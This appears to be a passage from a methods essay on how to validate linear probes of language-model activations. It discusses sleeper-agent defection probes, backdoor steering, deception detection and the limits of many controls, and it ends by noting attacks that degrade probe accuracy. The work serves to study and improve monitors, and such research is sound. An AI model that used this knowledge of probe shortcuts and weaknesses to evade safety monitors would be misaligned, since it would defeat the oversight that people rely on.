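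Transfer to new data also tests only the correlations that the new data breaks. Anthropic's probe moved from a question about helpfulness to coding prompts, which rules out topic, length and the year as shortcuts learned from the training pair. The team then repeated the experiment with other base models, triggers, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour, and the method worked every time. But somebody had inserted a backdoor into all of those models. If inserting a backdoor makes the feature prominent, it would do so in every model, so these successes are not evidence against the team's warning.

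The same limitation applies to later work on open models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a defection probe as a baseline and added its direction to the activations of models with several different backdoors. For three of the backdoors, this produced the target behaviour on 99% to 100% of prompts without a trigger. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts reduced the success of those three backdoors by 38%, 4% and 1%. The direction can therefore cause the behaviour in models it was not fitted to, but the triggers seem to work mostly through something else. Adding the direction strongly might also produce some of these behaviours through general disruption, since two of the three backdoors make the model misclassify the sentiment of a text.

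One reader of Anthropic's post suggested a better test: train a sleeper agent with a penalty for linearly separating triggered prompts from the rest. If the model could learn to misbehave without separating them, the probe's success would depend on how the team trained the original models. If it couldn't, or became much less capable, that would be more reason to expect the signal in naturally deceptive models.

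In tests without a backdoor, the recipe has been unreliable. When von Klinski and colleagues used the "Are you a helpful AI?" pair to detect false answers by personas, the pair scored 0.549 on Llama 3.3 70B, 0.178 on Gemma 3 and 0.632 on Gemma 4. This is a different task, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they count against the idea that the pair captures a general concept of honesty. On the test where a character privately holds a false belief, the pair scored 1.000 on Llama and 0.001 on Gemma 4. A researcher who saw only the Llama result could easily have concluded that one question was enough to find truth.

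A probe's failure to transfer to a new dataset is harder to interpret than its success on a dataset that breaks the relevant correlation, so it helps to refit the probe on the new data as well.

### What a single pair can overfit

Defenders of one-pair probes can rightly say that a single pair is too little for a probe to learn patterns that exist only across many examples, such as hard questions tending to come from one source or false statements usually being longer. Anthropic's pair contained no code or dates, and the team decided which answer counted as dangerous before testing the probe, so the score of 0.993 can't come from fitting the test prompts. The null result on Claude 2 also makes it unlikely that a general property of "yes" and "no" explains the score.

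The reply is wrong about differences within the pair. If two examples differ in truth, wording and likelihood, the direction includes all three differences in full, and there are no other examples to cancel any of them. The proof by Kumar and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because it applies to any confound that separates the examples nearest to the boundary. With only one positive and one negative example, those two are the nearest, so the proof covers any feature that differs between them.

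The choice of pair therefore matters a lot, as it did for the instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues, even though each of their probes learned from many statements. A researcher who tries many pairs and reports the best one can also overfit by doing so, although each probe has almost no data to fit. Anthropic's result is fairly safe from this objection, because the helpfulness question was one of the first the team tried and the set of 50 questions also scored above 0.99. Averaging over 50 questions removes much of what is specific to any one of them, but it keeps whatever they all share, including the difference between an answer the model would normally give and one it would not.

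## What each control can and cannot rule out

A probe can pass a well-known check and still depend entirely on a shortcut, because many of the usual checks test for something else.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe finds a property in the activations or just learns it from the training labels. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "run" gets tag 7, it keeps tag 7 in every sentence, whether it is a noun or a verb there. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then compared the two accuracies:

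selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have memorised most of its answers.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) argue that the control score does not depend on the probe alone. They repeated the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. On the copy, the score fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a small neural network and from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression. It should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe's ability to memorise. Memorising a word's tag requires recognising the word, which is easier from some activations than from others.

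The control task and the random model also led to opposite conclusions about one method. Li and colleagues' own method trains a short prefix that makes GPT-2 output the label itself. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods (19.8), but on the random model it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than it would get by always guessing the most common tag. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations, but it is harder to interpret across layers or models.

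High selectivity also doesn't rule out shortcuts. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks for separating genuine decodability from "spurious exploitation", but control tasks can do this only if the exploitation is memorisation. German nouns start with a capital letter, so a probe that detects capitals would have high selectivity, because it would do well at finding German nouns and badly on random tags.

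Control tasks are also hard to apply to most safety probes. Belinkov points out that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. A statement in a truth dataset usually appears only once, so learning a random label for it can't help a probe with any test example. A researcher can instead assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a template or a source, as the origin control did for token positions. This measures how easily a probe could recognise the template, but not whether a probe trained on the real labels does so.

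### Shuffled labels

In a more common check, researchers shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and test it against the real labels. If the score falls to chance, they often conclude that the original probe found a real signal.

Suppose a dataset has 100 true answers of 20 words each and 100 false answers of 60 words each. Shuffling the labels assigns each label to about 50 short answers and 50 long ones, so neither length nor truth predicts the label any longer. A probe that reads length and a probe that reads truth will both fall to an AUROC of about 0.5, so the test can't distinguish them.

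Mishra and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from this test. Their correctness probes scored 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones, and they conclude that the probe reads correctness and "not spurious structure". The result shows only that something in the activations goes with the label. *From Encoding to Generation* reports a more informative set of baselines for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions:

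| Method in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier given weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe passes the shuffle test almost perfectly, yet word counts alone account for about five-sixths of its advantage over chance.

Shuffling the labels catches procedural errors, such as test examples that leak into training. It also shows how much a researcher gains by trying many layers and reporting the best. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, probes with shuffled labels scored about 0.56 on average at their best layer, and 0.622 in one case. These scores are a fairer baseline than 0.488 for a probe reported at its best layer.

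The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of m shuffled probes score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that the smallest possible p-value with 20 shuffles is 1/21, or about 0.048. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 shuffles.

The same study uses a better version of the test, which shuffles labels only among examples that match on the confounds. Suppose 80 of 100 long answers are false and 20 of 100 short ones are. If the researcher shuffles labels within each group, 80 of the long answers are still labeled false, and a probe that reads only length is still right 80% of the time. If the probe trained on the original labels is right 81% of the time, it adds almost nothing to length, but to reach 95% it would have to use other information too. This version exposes a shortcut only if the researcher measured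 it and used it to form the groups.

### Text-only baselines

To find out how much the text gives away, a researcher trains a classifier on simple features of it, using the same labels and the same split as for the probe. She can then measure what the activations add:

gain = AUROC(text features and activations) − AUROC(text features)

Classifiers given only surface features of the text often predict the labels well. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in 14 public safety datasets and got AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a classifier given only length reached 0.995, even though the probes in that study beat a word-based baseline by at least ten points in most settings.

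Wu and Wei responded by building datasets from minimal pairs, two examples that share nearly all their text. For one dataset, Claude wrote harmful requests and a harmless version of each, changing "twenty pound notes" to "stage money notes" in one pair. Minimal pairs reduce word shortcuts but don't always remove them. Among about 520,000 pairs, 13,896 more had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one. Editing reduced the difference to 7,377.

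When a probe beats a text baseline, the gap measures how much easier the label is to read from the model's activations than from the text. It does not show that the text lacks the information, because the model computes its activations from the text. A good enough text classifier could match any probe, if necessary by running the model itself. A probe may also beat word counts by recognising a shortcut that they miss, such as sarcasm.

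A tie also doesn't show that the activations contain nothing of interest. Suppose every false statement in a dataset contains the word "not" and no true statement does. A word-based classifier and a probe will both score 1.00, even if the model represents truth perfectly, and we can't determine from the dataset which feature the probe uses. The two can also tie but be wrong on different statements, as seems to have happened in Kirin's logic task. A combined classifier then does better than either.

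### Models with random weights

Another baseline trains the same kind of probe on activations from a copy of the model with random weights. Such probes often beat chance. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), untrained layers of an image network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews above chance from a language model with random weights.

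The random layers haven't learned anything about sentiment, but they pass on information about the words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on random models were about as accurate as probes on the embedding layer. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports above-chance scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for random models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training, and likewise attributes the random models' scores to similarities between the input embeddings. A probe on the embeddings can therefore replace much of this test with less compute.

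A large gap between the trained and random models shows that training made the label easier to read. But training also teaches a model to represent tone, topic and genre. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset is angry and every harmless one is polite. A probe might score 0.62 on the random model and 0.95 on the trained one because only the trained model represents anger.

A small accuracy gap between trained and untrained models is also ambiguous. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate at parts of speech, compared with 96.3% for a probe on an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the trained layer's probe relied less on recognising individual words. Voita and Titov report that description length also clearly distinguishes trained models from random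 ones where accuracy does not.

### Holding out whole groups

A random split puts examples from the same template or source in both the training and test data. Suppose a dataset has ten question templates, and the model gets nearly every question wrong in five of them and right in the other five. A probe can learn which templates go with wrong answers and score almost perfectly on new questions from those templates. If the researcher keeps two whole templates out of training, the probe can't learn which answers go with them. Repeating the test with different templates held out gives a steadier estimate, since a result from only two templates could be luck.

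Each split tests only whether a probe generalizes to the kind of thing held out. Wu and Wei hold out whole relations in their truth dataset, so a probe might train on birthplaces and be tested on political parties. In their jailbreak dataset, they hold out request pairs but not the 261 wrappers around them. Both requests in a pair have the same wrapper, so it can't reveal the label, but the test doesn't show whether the probe would work with a new wrapper. Their moderation dataset holds out the content but not the policy clauses. If annotators find violations of one clause more often than of another, the clause itself helps predict the label in both the training and test data.

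Grouped splits don't remove a cue that all the groups share. Wu and Wei's word-based classifiers scored 0.70 to 1.00 even with folds that kept each conversation or template together. If wrong answers are longer in all ten templates, a probe that detects only length will still score well on held-out templates.

### Subtracting a measured confound

If a researcher has measured a confound, she can try to remove it from the activations. For each number in the activation h, she fits a straight line that predicts it from the confound c, then keeps what the line does not explain:

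h̃ = h − (a + b·c)

She takes a and b from the training data, then trains a new probe on h̃. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), removing prompt length in this way lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, while length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trained probes to detect dubious claims about research methods. Removing the direction that tracked length lowered the AUROC on new subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79.

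Both probes still did well without the straight-line effect of length, but other effects of length may remain. Suppose right answers are always about 50 words long, while half the wrong ones are 10 words long and half are 90. If the model represents "medium length" as a feature, a straight-line fit on length explains none of it. Subtracting that fit therefore leaves the feature intact, and the new probe can still score perfectly by using length. Comparing examples within narrow length ranges would reveal this.

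The opposite error is over-control, which removes the concept along with the confound. Suppose a model writes 60 words when it lies and 20 when it is honest, because a lie needs a cover story. One number in the activation represents deception perfectly, with d = 1 for lies and d = −1 for honest answers. Length is then 40 + 20d, so the fitted line is

d = (length − 40) / 20

Subtracting it leaves zero for every example, and the probe falls to chance even though it was detecting deception. The result would be the same if d represented length and the researcher had happened to collect long lies. No calculation on these data can distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to change the length herself, for example by asking for one-sentence answers to every question.

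### Making the concept and the confound disagree

A conflict test set deliberately breaks the link between the concept and a confound, and it can be either crossed or reversed. A crossed set has equal numbers of every combination of the two, so the confound alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes whether video models have seen enough evidence to answer a question, builds a crossed set by using the same stretch of video in both examples of a pair. A reversed set contains only the combinations missing from the training data.

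Suppose the true answers in the training data are short and the false ones are long. One probe reads only truth, another only length, and a third adds the two with equal weight. If both features take just two values, the AUROCs for truth are:

| Test answers | Truth only | Length only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| True short, false long (as in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
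| True long, false short (reversed) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mixed probe scores well on the crossed set even though half of its score comes from length. The reversed set shows this reliance on length much more clearly. But a probe that uses neither feature could also score 0.5 on the reversed set, so it helps to report results on both sets.

Conflict sets give more direct evidence than most controls because they test the fitted probe itself, not just which shortcuts a probe could learn from the data. The two-by-two format design and the tests by von Klinski and colleagues exposed shortcuts that ordinary held-out data had not revealed. If a probe fails, researchers can add conflicting examples to its training data, but they then need a different set to test the retrained probe.

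A conflict set tests only for the confounds its designer thought of. If the false answers contain more invented names, reversing the length difference between true and false answers leaves that cue in place. For example, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three conflict tests on Gemma 4 but still failed on persona answers.

### Erasing a direction

None of the checks so far shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. Amnesic probing tries to test this by removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For a probe with weights w, the simplest version removes the part of each activation that lies along w:

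h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that erasing a probe's direction usually removes very little information. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) for a true statement and (−1, −1) for a false one, and the probe uses only the first number. Erasing its direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can tell true from false using the second number. If the model uses the second number too, its answers won't change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use information about truth.

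The same thing happened in real networks. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. After he erased one direction, a refitted probe was as accurate as before in every case he checked. He then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly fits a probe and erases its direction until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a limit. On two of the three tasks, erasing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Erasing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while erasing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

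The comparison with random directions is needed because erasing many directions can damage a model whatever they represent. On the third task, erasing 100 random directions out of 128 removed 31% to 64% of the accuracy above chance. *LEACE* (2023) raises the same concern about earlier experiments with iterative projection, which removed hundreds of dimensions and still left parts of speech readable after 20 rounds. It gives a formula that makes a concept unreadable to every linear probe in one step. Even after complete linear erasure, the information could remain in a nonlinear form.

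Erasure can also remove too much when a concept is correlated with something else. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses the example of singular and plural verbs. If some verbs occur mostly in the plural, a verb's identity helps to predict its number, so removing all information about number would also remove the verb's identity. Similarly, in a truth dataset where most false statements are about medicine, removing everything that predicts truth would also remove information about whether a statement is about medicine.

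Kumar and colleagues argue that erasure methods inherit the weakness of the probes they rely on, because the erased direction will usually include correlated features. A large change in behaviour after erasure therefore doesn't show that the model was using the concept. A null result is also hard to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that erasing labels that the model clearly depended on often had no effect, especially when there were few classes and therefore few directions to remove.

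### Pushing along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h̃ = h + αv

If subtracting a direction from a model's activations changes its behaviour much more than subtracting a random vector of the same length, the direction has a causal effect, but possibly through a confound. Suppose a deception direction is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents deception and the second a tendency to answer "No". Subtracting five units of it changes the activation by (−3, −4). If the model's reply depends only on the second number, the model will answer "No" less often. A researcher who measures lying by counting false denials will then conclude that the model has become more honest, even though the change in the deception component had no effect.

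She can test for this by measuring something else that the concept and the confound would affect differently. Here, she could include questions whose false answer is "Yes". If subtracting the direction makes the model falsely answer "Yes" more often, the direction works through the answer word. Very strong steering can also disrupt the model in general, so it is best to report results for several strengths.

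A monitor doesn't need to pass either kind of intervention test. Barez and colleagues make this point about the sleeper-agent probes, which are meant to detect the trigger whether or not the direction they read affects the model's behavior.

### The controls side by side

For the two interventions in this table, a "pass" means that the behaviour changes more than it does for random directions.

| Control | What a pass makes unlikely | What a pass leaves open | What a failure does not show |
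|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorised individual words | Shortcuts that also work on new words | That the activations lack the property |
| Shuffled labels | Chance or a faulty procedure explains the score | Every shortcut in the data | Which step went wrong |
| Shuffling within matched groups | The matched confounds explain the whole score | Confounds that nobody matched | That the concept is absent |
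| Text-only baseline | That classifier's cues explain the whole score | Cues that need a better reader | That the activations add nothing |
| Random weights | Word identity and network structure explain the whole score | Confounds that training teaches a model to represent | That training added nothing |
| Grouped split | The probe recognised templates or sources | Cues that all groups share | That a refitted probe would fail too |
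| Subtracting a confound | Its straight-line effect explains the score | Curved effects and unmeasured confounds | That the probe was reading the confound |
| Conflict test set | The probe relies mainly on the confounds that the set breaks | All other confounds | That the information is missing |
| Erasure | The erased directions don't matter to the model | Whether the concept or a correlate matters | That the model doesn't use the concept |
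| Steering | The direction has no specific effect | Which part of the direction acts | That the concept has no effect |

### An order of work

Someone building a probe dataset can find most of the serious problems before running a model. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because they often show that the data need to change, and any change means collecting the activations again.

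1. **Compare the classes by hand and with simple counts.** Tabulate length, source, template, answer token and token position for each label. Then train classifiers on length alone, source alone and the words. This takes minutes. If one of them does nearly as well as a good probe would, rebalance the data or write matched pairs. The four-class scheme is one way to stop the answer alone from predicting the label.
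2. **Fix the split.** Remove duplicates, decide what should be new at test time, and hold out whole groups of it. Wu and Wei rejected one sycophancy dataset because it used a single template and had 53.6% label leakage between training and test.
3. **Collect the activations and reuse them.** The embedding probe, shuffled labels, matched groups and subtraction of confounds need only new probes, which are cheap to fit. Repeat the choice of layer inside each shuffle.
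4. **Ask the model directly.** The logit margin costs about one more run over the data, and any claim that the probe finds something the model doesn't express depends on it.
5. **Run a model with random weights** if the claim is about what training taught the model. This costs as much as collecting the original activations. Someone who only wants a monitor can skip it.
6. **Write conflict test sets.** This takes more labour, because somebody has to produce unusual examples and check their labels. A label check that Wu and Wei ran on their matched requests flagged 5.26% of the pairs.
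7. **Intervene on the model** if the claim is that it uses the property. Each strength, layer and random comparison needs its own run, and somebody has to grade the output.

Belinkov doesn't think every study has to run every control, and the choice should depend on the claim. For most safety probes, the text-only baseline, a grouped split and at least one conflict set are more useful than a control task or a shuffle test.

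A reader can interpret a probe's score only if the paper also reports where the labels came from, which examples the researchers filtered out, what the split held out, and how the text-only baseline scored on the same test examples. The paper should also report how many layers and probes the researchers tried and whether they used the test data to choose the best one. It should list scores on conflict sets separately, because 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.50, which looks like chance performance even though the probe is relying heavily on a shortcut.

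Papers should report figures for each control, because a pass depends on how hard the test was. *Latent Safety Probes* sets a good example by listing its checks, their thresholds and its failures, including 4 of 22 tests of its contrast pairs. Replacing words with synonyms lowered AUROC by only 0.7 points, but the test covered 820 of 4,000 items, and any fall of less than 15 points would have passed. A limited attack on the activations lowered AUROC by an average of 7.2 points across all scenarios, while a stronger attack on the same probes lowered it by 50.6 points in the one scenario tested.
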